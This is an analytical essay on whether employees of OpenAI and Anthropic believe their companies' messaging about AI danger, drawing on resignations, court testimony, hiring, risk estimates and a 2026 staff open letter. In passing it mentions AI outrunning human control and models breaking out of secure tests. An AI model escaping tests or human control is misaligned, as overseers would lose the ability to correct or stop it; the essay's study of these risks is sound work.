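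The refusals show what OpenAI's leaders prioritized, but not that they doubted the danger. They may have thought superintelligence was far off, or that theoretical work on it was a poor use of chips. After the team collapsed, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones.

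Office politics may also have contributed to the shortage of chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who jointly led the team, voted in November 2023 to fire Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start.

### Why safety staff left

Jan Leike, the team's other leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, said he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. In August, Fortune (2024) described an exodus of AGI safety researchers. Kokotajlo told the magazine he was disappointed but not surprised that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven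 Adler, who had also quit, accused AI companies in January 2025 of taking a risky gamble with humanity.

These people still believed in the danger when they left, but they no longer believed that OpenAI, or AI companies in general, would handle it well. Kokotajlo's account fits poorly with the idea that staff internalise the company's messaging, because his trust fell while he was working there and hearing its assurances every day. He seems instead to have changed his mind in response to evidence, though people who explain a resignation in public may make their reasons sound neater than they were.

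Former employees' silence is much weaker evidence of what they believed. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging the ban, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But staff who left quietly while these agreements were in use may have shared Leike's complaints.

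In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) reports that they asked for more openness and for whistleblower protection, and that estimates of the chance of catastrophe or extinction ran as high as 70 percent. The typical employee's estimate may have been very different, since the most worried people had the most reason to speak. OpenAI began as a nonprofit devoted to building AGI safely, and it had recruited people who would mind if it changed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that, because of this origin, OpenAI had arguably set itself up for such protests more than other technology giants had.

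### What came out in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI at its founding and given it $38 million, sued in 2024 and accused its leaders of betraying its mission. The lawsuit made some private records public. In May 2015, seven months before the founding, Altman had emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This is an early version of the comparative claim, made in private before there was a company to promote, which suggests that Altman held the belief before it became a public message. However, he was also trying to persuade a rich potential backer to support the project.

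Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified at the trial in spring 2026 that when she joined, it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues", but that over time the company became "more like a product-focused organization", as quoted in NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. She also testified that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, released GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board evaluated it. According to a trial report on SarkariForms, OpenAI eventually closed both of its long-term safety teams, and about half of Campbell's team left the company.

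Musk's lawyers had called her to testify, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that all three witnesses the jury heard that day suggested OpenAI was neglecting its mission. Another employee's testimony was less helpful to Musk, who presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission. The employee said Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). At least some staff, then, had cared enough about safety to confront one of the company's most powerful backers.

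Altman's own testimony is hard to rely on. He had a lot to lose, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from three former OpenAI insiders, including Sutskever. The verdict did not settle whether Altman was credible. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

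O'Brien (2026) observed in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that both men agreed on one point, that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. This need for money may explain more about OpenAI than any change in belief. Someone who believes that safety depends on being at the frontier, and that only investors can fund frontier work, can accept each commercial step without giving up the original mission.

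### Leo Gao's account

The most direct description of OpenAI staff's beliefs comes from Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who joined the discussion of *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* in November 2025. He guessed that "the vast majority" of people there do not take existential risk from AGI seriously, and that most probably do not take AGI itself seriously either. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave.

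Other commenters were astonished that employees of AI companies could fail to take their leaders seriously when those leaders keep saying that their work could cause human extinction. One asked whether discussing the subject was taboo. Gao replied that no taboo was necessary because most people's jobs are just jobs, and he doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. He also thought it very hard for leaders to make employees believe specific things.

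He did not think OpenAI was purging worried employees. He knew of only one person it had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to the superalignment announcement, and he considered the circumstances complicated. Most worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. One commenter argued that a company is in effect filtering out worried people if it makes them feel sidelined and discourages others from applying.

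This is one employee's impression, and Gao called it a guess. He says he works on alignment, so he may set a high bar for what counts as taking the risk seriously. No published survey appears to have measured how seriously OpenAI's staff take the risk, and the AIWI survey covers raising concerns, not estimates of risk.

Campbell's testimony supports the idea that talk of AGI safety became less common. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, thought safety was "more of a thing" at OpenAI than outsiders might guess, with many people working on it. But he saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech and self-harm, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. Another employee wrote in an online discussion that extinction was very much worth worrying about, but that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades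 were "tiny". The employee felt good about speeding up OpenAI's progress. It is unclear whether Gao would count this person as taking the risk seriously, so a useful survey would have to ask for probabilities.

OpenAI's account of its internal debate is more favourable. In its 2025 statement, it said it believed in "a culture of healthy discussion" and especially wanted to hear from people who disagreed with its position on AI risk. It also said it tests models before and after release, publishes safety research and works with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Gao's comments partly support the claim about discussion, since he described his colleagues' views in public and found no taboo. But people can be free to speak and still have little influence. The superalignment team, for example, had too few chips despite its public mandate.

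### Hiring, growth or persuasion?

OpenAI's growth could explain much of what Gao describes. He said the company had roughly doubled every year he had been there. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) reports that it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the little more than a year that French-Owen worked there, and that he was in the top 30 percent by length of service when he left. If these round figures are right, about 900 of the original 1,000 were still there, so newcomers could have changed the average opinion much more than departures could.

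Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of the original staff took the danger seriously and only 20 percent of the newcomers did.

| | Staff | Take the danger seriously | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| After 25 worried people leave | 975 | 575 | 59% |
| After 2,000 people join | 2,975 | 975 | 33% |

The share of staff who are worried falls from a majority to a third without anyone changing their mind, almost entirely because of hiring. Gao said that people who arrive from Google or Amazon bring those companies' cultures with them and tend to stick together, which is a reason to expect something like this. The resignations also mattered because, according to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only member of the superalignment team with enough standing to win computing power for it.

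Selection may be too strong a word for this, because fast hiring could produce an indifferent majority even if no recruiter preferred indifference and no worried candidate turned down an offer. A company that triples in size has to hire people who have never thought much about extinction, because there are not enough people who have. OpenAI advertised for such people in 2023, when it urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch".

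If Gao is right, most staff do not seem to have internalised the claim that AI is dangerous. This is weaker evidence against self-persuasion than it looks, because an engineer who improves ChatGPT's memory never has to argue that AI could kill everyone. Executives, policy staff and some safety researchers are the ones who make that argument. Leike and Sutskever wrote the superalignment announcement, and Leike, at least, was still convinced of the danger when he left, but both had chosen to work on the problem before they wrote about it. It is unknown whether writing about it made them more certain.

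Some critics would say that OpenAI never had much belief in its safety mission to pass on to staff. *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, an essay by an outsider, advised readers to ignore the company's words and look at its actions, which resembled those of any fast-growing technology start-up that did not find AI very scary. Gao's account offers a less sinister explanation for this pattern. If most employees don't find AI scary, the company will behave like an ordinary start-up even if its leaders believe their own warnings.

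### The claims that may have stuck

Staff might have ignored the danger claim and still absorbed the more comfortable parts of the message. Gao reported that colleagues do justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, and that another company would step in if OpenAI stopped. This resembles the comparative claim but is weaker, because OpenAI said in its Charter that its presence at the frontier would help, while these employees say only that their absence would make no difference. People in many industries say the same about their jobs without having learned it from company messaging, and an OpenAI employee could believe it without ever having thought about whether the company is safer than its competitors.

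An engineer who tells herself that the work would happen anyway can go on thinking it is dangerous. This excuse could keep her from changing her mind, as the twenty dollars may have done for Festinger and Carlsmith's students. But the 2024 replication gives this idea little support.

There is less evidence about whether staff believe OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. The employee who called the odds of disaster tiny gave reasons that had little to do with the safeguards, mainly that dangerous superintelligence was a long way off and that humanity would respond to it. He may never have formed an opinion about the safeguards, since someone who does not take AGI seriously would see no need for them.

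Staff could still become too confident through their daily work. Gao wrote that alignment projects get "a huge boost" if they make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in the current product. As a result, he thought, much of the work described as alignment is about the current model and not about AGI. This work produces quick and often encouraging results, so the people doing it may come to trust OpenAI's safeguards. That trust could be justified for a chatbot that refuses to help with self-harm, but they may extend it to systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI warned against this in 2023, when it wrote that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

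Fixing small problems in today's products could make OpenAI staff more confident that safeguards will work on far more capable models, even if nobody repeated a slogan. To test this, OpenAI could ask staff to estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail on the current model, and then on one far more capable than any person. If staff who work on today's products gave much lower estimates for the second model than colleagues hired at the same time for other work, the habit of fixing small problems would be a likely cause.

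## Anthropic: recruiting and leading around a belief in AI danger

Anthropic has tried to hire people who had already thought about extinction, whereas OpenAI's rapid hiring brought in many who had never thought much about it. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, several former employees told Nolan. Most of their early recruits came from the AI safety community and feared AI before they arrived, so that fear did not come from Anthropic's messaging. But they could not have arrived with settled opinions about Anthropic's safeguards or its effect on the industry, because the company was too new to have much of either. If Anthropic's messaging has changed its staff's beliefs, it is more likely to have changed them on those two subjects.

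### The culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee chosen for the task. Axios reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said Anthropic has held these interviews "since day one". According to a November 2026 Washington Post article, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) and based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos, even applicants for back-office jobs had the interview. A hiring manager described it in a text message to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Palazzolo writes in *The Cult of Anthropic* that most firms use such conversations as a sanity check, and thinks Anthropic's recruiting process may help explain why its staff seem more ideologically devoted than those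 of any other developer.

One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remember a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said the question about shares was not part of the interview in the past, and anonymous posters online place it in 2025. If they are right, Anthropic added the question when its shares were already worth a great deal. One candidate told the interviewer they would not be happy with worthless shares, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

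Candidates can guess the right answer to this question, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before they interview. The founder of a coaching company told Bloomberg that this made sense if it raised their salary by $200,000. The candidates who care most about money therefore have the most reason to practise appearing not to care about it.

Interviewers also have to screen a very different group of applicants than they did at first. According to Fortune, Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 some two years later, when it was hiring many salespeople and support engineers. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees, at most 4 percent of whom had been there in late 2023. Suppose, with invented figures, that interviewers always accept 90 percent of the candidates who care about the mission.

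| Applicants who care about the mission | Share of the others who pass anyway | New staff who care about the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 67% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 60%, after coaching | 14% |

The interviewers are equally strict in the first two rows, but believers fall from two thirds of new staff to a quarter because fewer of them apply. A company that once hired mostly believers could therefore, with the same interview, now hire mostly people who don't share the belief but know what believers say.

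In February 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had done an "extraordinarily good job" of making sure that everyone trusted everyone else to be there "for the right reason" (Fortune, 2026). By August he was worried that new employees were not joining for the mission, according to *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026). The new staff may have changed in those six months, or he may have had doubts in February and kept them to himself.

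### What Amodei tells his staff

Once people join, they hear often from Amodei, who writes essays and long memos and gives a talk to the whole company twice a month. In these talks, which staff jokingly call a "Dario Vision Quest", he opens a sprawling document and discusses AI, politics, war and society, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. He has asked Anthropic's economists to model how the "singularity", a period of runaway AI progress, would affect output and unemployment. One investor called him more of a religious leader than a chief executive.

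The same profile describes a closed meeting in which a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused because he thought AI raised questions of human survival. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. Amodei probably believes the danger claim, since he rejected a cheerful message in private, among people who stood to profit from it, though he may also have judged that a bleak message would sell better.

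The Post listed three beliefs that people inside Anthropic treat as obvious: that AI superior to humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. The first two matter most to the comparative claim. If superhuman AI is coming regardless, stopping would only let someone else take the lead, and if China must not get it first, slowing down looks dangerous too. An employee who accepts both beliefs has accepted most of the argument for Anthropic's existence, even without considering whether Anthropic makes the world safer.

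In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", but he rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as "false and self-fulfilling". The belief that the passage is inevitable could also be self-fulfilling, because if staff at every leading developer think nobody can stop AI, none of them will try. Amodei could reply that a belief can be self-fulfilling and still correct, since one company cannot control what its rivals do. But then the case for continuing to develop AI depends on evidence about those rivals, and people inside Anthropic would need to examine that evidence rather than treat the conclusion as obvious.

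It is unclear how much the talks change anyone's mind. If Janis and King were right about improvised speeches, Amodei should be more likely to persuade himself than to persuade his audience. Employees who conduct culture interviews may also persuade themselves, because they discuss the mission with one candidate after another. But colleagues are likely to nominate people who already believe in the mission, so the interviewers are not a random sample of employees.

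Like a flattered chief executive, Amodei could mistake his staff's agreement for independent support, since he hires people who share his beliefs and explains those beliefs to them twice a month. According to the profile, some investors complain that he rarely listens to anyone outside his inner circle. But an early employee remembers the leadership as very responsive to criticism, so the problem may have been less severe when the company was small.

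### The 2022 memo and the public figures

A memo Amodei wrote to staff in 2022 later appeared in court records, so his private and public estimates of AI risk can be compared directly. The Post reported that he put the chance of AGI causing the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent on the current trajectory. He added that truly capable AI seemed more powerful and dangerous than nuclear weapons.

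He first gave a public figure the following year, a range of 10 to 25 percent, on the Logan Bartlett Show podcast, according to TheBlaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cited the same range in June 2025. That September he told a conference in Washington that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

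| Date | Where the figure appeared | Estimate | Outcome described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Internal memo | 20–30% | Humanity destroyed or permanently stunted |
| 2023 | Podcast | 10–25% | Humanity destroyed, as the press reported it |
| June 2025 | Press article citing his figure | 10–25% | Humanity destroyed |
| September 2025 | Answer on stage | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| September 2026 | Press article citing his figure | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" |

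The last row comes from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which also warns that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's public phrase "really, really badly" could cover all of these, while the memo's estimate covers only permanent ruin, so if anything he was slightly more pessimistic in private. This difference may not be real, because the memo's estimate was based on AI development staying on its current path, and his public estimates may have allowed for improvement.

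This is strong evidence against the idea that the danger claim is only marketing. Someone exaggerating a danger for publicity would give a higher figure in public than in private, and Amodei did not. He also wrote the memo before Anthropic released Claude to the public, so he had no customers to impress. But the internal memo may not show what he privately believed, because a chief executive who wants people to work hard on safety has a reason to tell them that the stakes are high.

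His worry appears to predate the company. Before GPT-3 was trained, his safety team at OpenAI feared it might turn out to be AGI, and this delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months, according to the profile in 凤凰网. He wrote memos there on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. The team was wrong about GPT-3, but its fear was probably sincere, since people do not usually delay such a large investment over a fear they are faking.

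The estimates also changed little. If repeating the danger claim had strengthened Amodei's belief in it, his figure would probably have risen over three years of interviews and talks. If he had been learning from evidence, it might have moved as AI improved, though good and bad news may have cancelled out. He may instead have got used to giving the same answer. The 2026 figure repeats an older estimate, so it cannot show whether he became more worried that year, when he found the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable".

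None of these figures measures how well Anthropic's safeguards work. Someone who puts the overall risk at 25 percent may think nearly all of it comes from other companies, or that his own company contributes a large share. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He accepts the claim that AI is dangerous but not the claim that Anthropic is ready for it.

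The comparative claim needs two estimates, one of the risk with Anthropic at the frontier and one of the risk without it. A figure of 25 percent with Anthropic could mean that the company has reduced the risk from 30 percent or raised it from 20. If Amodei ever wrote down an estimate of the risk without Anthropic, it is not known to have come out in court. Anthropic now publishes assessments of the danger from its own models, which the evaluation group METR has reviewed, but they do not estimate the risk if the company did not exist.

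### Losing every argument

Ivan Vendrov had doubts about both untested claims while he worked at Anthropic. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023, when he had a junior role and about 40 people worked in the office. He wrote most of it from memory more than three years later, reconstructed the dialogue, and concentrated on emotional moments. He also says it does not describe what Anthropic is like.

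Anthropic had told him he could help decide how to use its models beneficially, but he found that others had already made most of the decisions. The company was pursuing uses such as automated customer support to earn revenue, so that it could raise more money and train bigger models. He also could not see how its alignment research would work on much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he suppressed his doubts.

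A month later a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He still felt the company was not doing what mattered, but found he could not "win any of the arguments", and decided he needed better arguments and stronger evidence. This looks like outward conformity by someone who suspected that his own judgement was at fault. It is not internalisation, because his doubts did not go away.

Vendrov may have lost the argument because his colleagues were right. But he was also a junior employee arguing with people who had thought about the strategy for years and had joined the company because of it. Like the engineers before the Challenger launch, he had reason to worry but no proof. A company that settles disagreements by argument will tend to overlook doubts that people cannot yet put into words. For example, Vendrov wrote in his journal, "I don't know why this is bad but it is," about the character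 of AI assistants, which reminded him of traumatised bureaucrats who would serve whoever was in power.

The journal entries are more reliable than the rest of his account because he wrote them at the time. His later memories could have shifted to fit his present, very critical opinion of Anthropic, especially if he has often told the story to people who share that opinion.

One of his memories also suggests the staff were less united than they looked. When someone said at lunch, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk" (existential risk), a teammate replied that some people just wanted to build cool things. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. After a few such pauses, people who aren't worried may stop saying so, and their colleagues would then overestimate how widely the fear is shared. The reporter Kevin Roose visited in 2023 and found that dread was "a dominant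 theme" of his conversations (quoted in Willison, 2023), but he could have heard this even if a quiet minority felt none.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith believed AI was dangerous before he joined Anthropic. He had spent years at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that investigated how much was at stake in AI. He summarised the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In a November 2025 post announcing his move, he named the distortion of his own views as one of the risks of working at Anthropic and listed precautions to protect his judgement.

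The litigation experiments suggested that knowing about a bias does little to protect against it. The post may be more useful than the warning, because it is a dated record of what he thought before he had colleagues or shares to consider. It is not fully independent, since he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith, who published his views before joining Anthropic, later helped write Claude's constitution, which defends the company's decision to build AI. Few people are known to have done both. If he answers the same questions again in a few years, readers can see whether his answers have moved towards the constitution. But they won't be able to tell whether writing it caused any change, because he will also have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

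### Giving the money away

Anthropic has tried to reduce the influence of money on its staff. When it offered Vendrov a job in 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity and told him all the founders had done so. He said yes, unsure whether the offer depended on his answer. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on its internal chat that this set the wrong tone and said he would prefer rice and beans.

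A donation pledge is more convincing than a good interview answer because keeping it costs money. Amodei has promised to donate 80 percent of his wealth. His shares were worth about $20 billion by the figures published at the flotation, so he would keep about $4 billion. But *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the prospectus describes the founders' pledges as revocable.

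People who keep a pledge to give away shares still have reason to care about the share price. Suppose an employee has shares worth $9 million and has promised two thirds to charity. If the price doubles, she gains $3 million and her charities gain $6 million, so she has both a selfish and a generous reason to want the company to grow. The generous reason may affect her judgement more because she is less likely to suspect it. She can at least recognise that hoping to get rich might make her too confident in the safeguards, but if she hopes to pay for medicine or safety research, she may feel that her pledge has already removed that bias.

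### Shares, votes and promises

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, Nolan reported, although its value later fell towards $1 trillion. Before trading began, Amodei gave a speech that the Post presented as a collection of his greatest hits. In it, he promised "unequivocally" that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control.

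The prospectus, however, warns that models could advance faster than the company's safeguards. That could not happen with Anthropic's own models if it took as long as necessary. Lawyers write such warnings to cover unlikely events, and Amodei may have been describing an intention rather than making a guarantee. Even so, Anthropic's claim that AI is dangerous has stayed much the same from the 2022 memo to the prospectus. Its claim that its safeguards are adequate was much stronger on stage than in the prospectus, which investors could use in a lawsuit. One would expect a claim to change with its audience in this way if it reflected outward conformity.

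New shareholders cannot use their votes to force Amodei to break his promise. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, according to 虎嗅网. They could slow down even if every other shareholder objected, though a lower share price would make it harder to raise money and keep staff. The arrangement also makes the founders' beliefs more important, because hardly anyone can outvote them if they have become too confident in the company's safeguards or its good influence.

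In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models, but it later removed the firm promise. 虎嗅网 reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said stopping training would do no good. That makes sense if other companies would carry on regardless, so he was using a comparison with competitors to justify weakening a promise about safeguards. The same reasoning could justify further retreats as long as competitors seemed worse. According to the same article, Tom Brown, another co-founder, promoted the prospect of AI improving itself as a reason to invest. Many people who fear AI regard building self-improving AI as one of the most dangerous steps a developer could take.

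Commercial success does not by itself show that Anthropic has abandoned its mission. Fortune (2026) noted that many of the measures the company took against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable, which helped it win business customers. This makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic believes its safety messaging, because its good behaviour has seldom clearly cost it money. For example, it lost government contracts by refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but Claude then became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store. Axios found it unclear whether such decisions had reduced revenue overall.

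### Is it responsible to gather power?

Some critics think Anthropic's sense of responsibility has become an excuse for ambition. A former employee who left in 2026 told the Post that people there see themselves as heroes who will "accrue great power" and think "it's responsible to acquire more power" because they will use it responsibly. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accused the company of making "pious claims" about preventing a catastrophe while bringing it closer through its flotation and the speed of its work.

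The investor Bill Gurley told The Information that a "virtuous" mission lets people "rationalize all types of behaviors". In *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, he accuses Anthropic of promoting rules that would protect it from competition. Brad Carson, a former congressman, answers that many of Amodei's critics envy his success. Gurley has no stake in Anthropic, while Carson runs a political nonprofit that the company supports. Neither of them shows what Anthropic's staff believe, and a person could support these rules out of sincere fear of open AI models or only to hurt the companies that release them.

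Vendrov (2026) makes a more careful version of this charge in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, arguing that the company gathers power on the condition that it can still be seen as good. He thinks its staff want to look good to themselves, to each other and to thinkers they admire, and that they make serious sacrifices for it. He does not accuse them of fooling the public. But the standard, he says, is often only to be better than Sam Altman, which leaves the company plenty of room to gather power.

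This theory is difficult to refute because it treats a sacrifice as a way to protect the company's image and a refusal to make one as a way to seek power. If a manager dropped a profitable project on safety grounds without telling colleagues why, that would be better evidence against the theory, because nobody could admire the sacrifice. Outsiders would rarely hear about such decisions.

Anthropic's defence is that it can start a race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that a developer could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". If customers prefer safer models, competitors will have to make theirs safer too. Anthropic needs to be large and successful for this to work, so growth is part of the plan. But if Anthropic loosens a safety promise, competitors can copy that just as easily.

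Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This view and the comparative claim could both be true, although they sound like opposites. As an invented example, suppose the first developer to build superintelligence determines what happens to humanity, and Anthropic has only one rival.

| Situation | Risk from Anthropic | Risk from the rival | Total risk |
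|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies compete | 70% chance of being first × 20% chance of disaster = 14% | 30% × 40% = 12% | 26% |
| Rival alone and still in a hurry | None | 100% × 40% = 40% | 40% |
| Rival alone and able to take its time | None | 100% × 20% = 20% | 20% |

When Anthropic and a hurried rival compete, Anthropic is more likely to cause a disaster because it is ahead, but the world is still safer than it would be with the rival alone. If Anthropic weakened its safeguards until its own chance of causing a disaster rose from 20 to 35 percent, the total chance of disaster would be 36.5 percent, and the company could still truthfully say it was better than the alternative. Being better than the alternative therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is safe enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this distinction by describing the company's safety culture as relatively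 strong but inadequate.

The third row reverses the result: if Anthropic's rival is hurrying because of competition from Anthropic, the world would be safer without Anthropic. Whether the second or third row is closer to reality depends on how fast other developers would move if Anthropic did not exist, which nobody at the company can observe. An employee can work there for years without seeing any result that contradicts the comparative claim, so her belief about it will depend heavily on what Amodei and her colleagues tell her.

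## Public dissent by AI company staff in 2026

If the staff of an AI company fully believed that its safeguards were good enough, few of them would say otherwise in public, and hardly any would make a personal sacrifice to do so. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a letter warning that AI might outrun human control. Two senior Anthropic researchers then said that nobody yet knew how to align superintelligence, and a colleague gave up his shares and left. This is evidence that staff did not fully believe their companies' safeguards were adequate. But some of these people were repeating what their chief executives had already said, which is much less risky than contradicting them.

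### A letter the bosses signed too

Employees of several developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

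The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's rough estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening. Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
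|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is the least reliable. Its headcount is far too small for all of Google and seems to cover only DeepMind. But the signatories include cloud and hardware staff, so the share of DeepMind staff who signed is probably lower.

Anthropic's high share could equally reflect unusual doubt among its staff or loyalty to the company. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, and the company endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had called in early June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, so employees who signed were supporting a position their employer already held. OpenAI also endorsed the letter. Altman said the company had helped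 shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

The letter's wording was also vague enough for people who disagree with each other to sign it. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models breaking out of secure tests or to machines replacing humanity. Readers cannot tell from a signature which of these risks the signer had in mind.

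Seventy signatories left comments on the first day. In the copy kept by akrolsmir, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but had seen it put pressure on developers to "cut corners on safety". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that nobody knows how to keep AI smarter than humans under control, and called the industry's attempt to build it "insane and suicidal". Both were questioning whether safeguards would be adequate. Swante Scholz of Google questioned whether his employer made the world safer at all, because he worried that it was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

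### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon signed the letter, as did Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior safety researchers at Anthropic. Six weeks later, on 8 September, Coxon resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years researching how to train models, all but four months of it at OpenAI.

In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, the researcher is quoted as writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which supports Leo Gao's guess about his colleagues there. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

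He objected more to where Anthropic was heading than to anything it had done. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected a company under pressure to race to "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. If he is right, staff who overestimate how reckless their rivals are will accept the comparative claim too easily.

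Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic, and gave a widely quoted estimate of extinction risk. He added that he believed the company was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reports that he also considers the danger from today's publicly available models low. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that researchers could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but could not yet align them reliably. He and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

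Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Self-persuasion could explain this, since senior staff probably spend more time explaining the danger to officials and reporters. But it could also be because they see more of the unreleased models, or because many of Anthropic's longest-serving employees already feared AI when they joined.

According to paddo, Mowshowitz described the response to Coxon as a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already think once they see others doing it. If so, some Anthropic staff who had kept quiet already had doubts, and the public record from before September overstates staff confidence in the company.

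Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which only compares it with its competitors.

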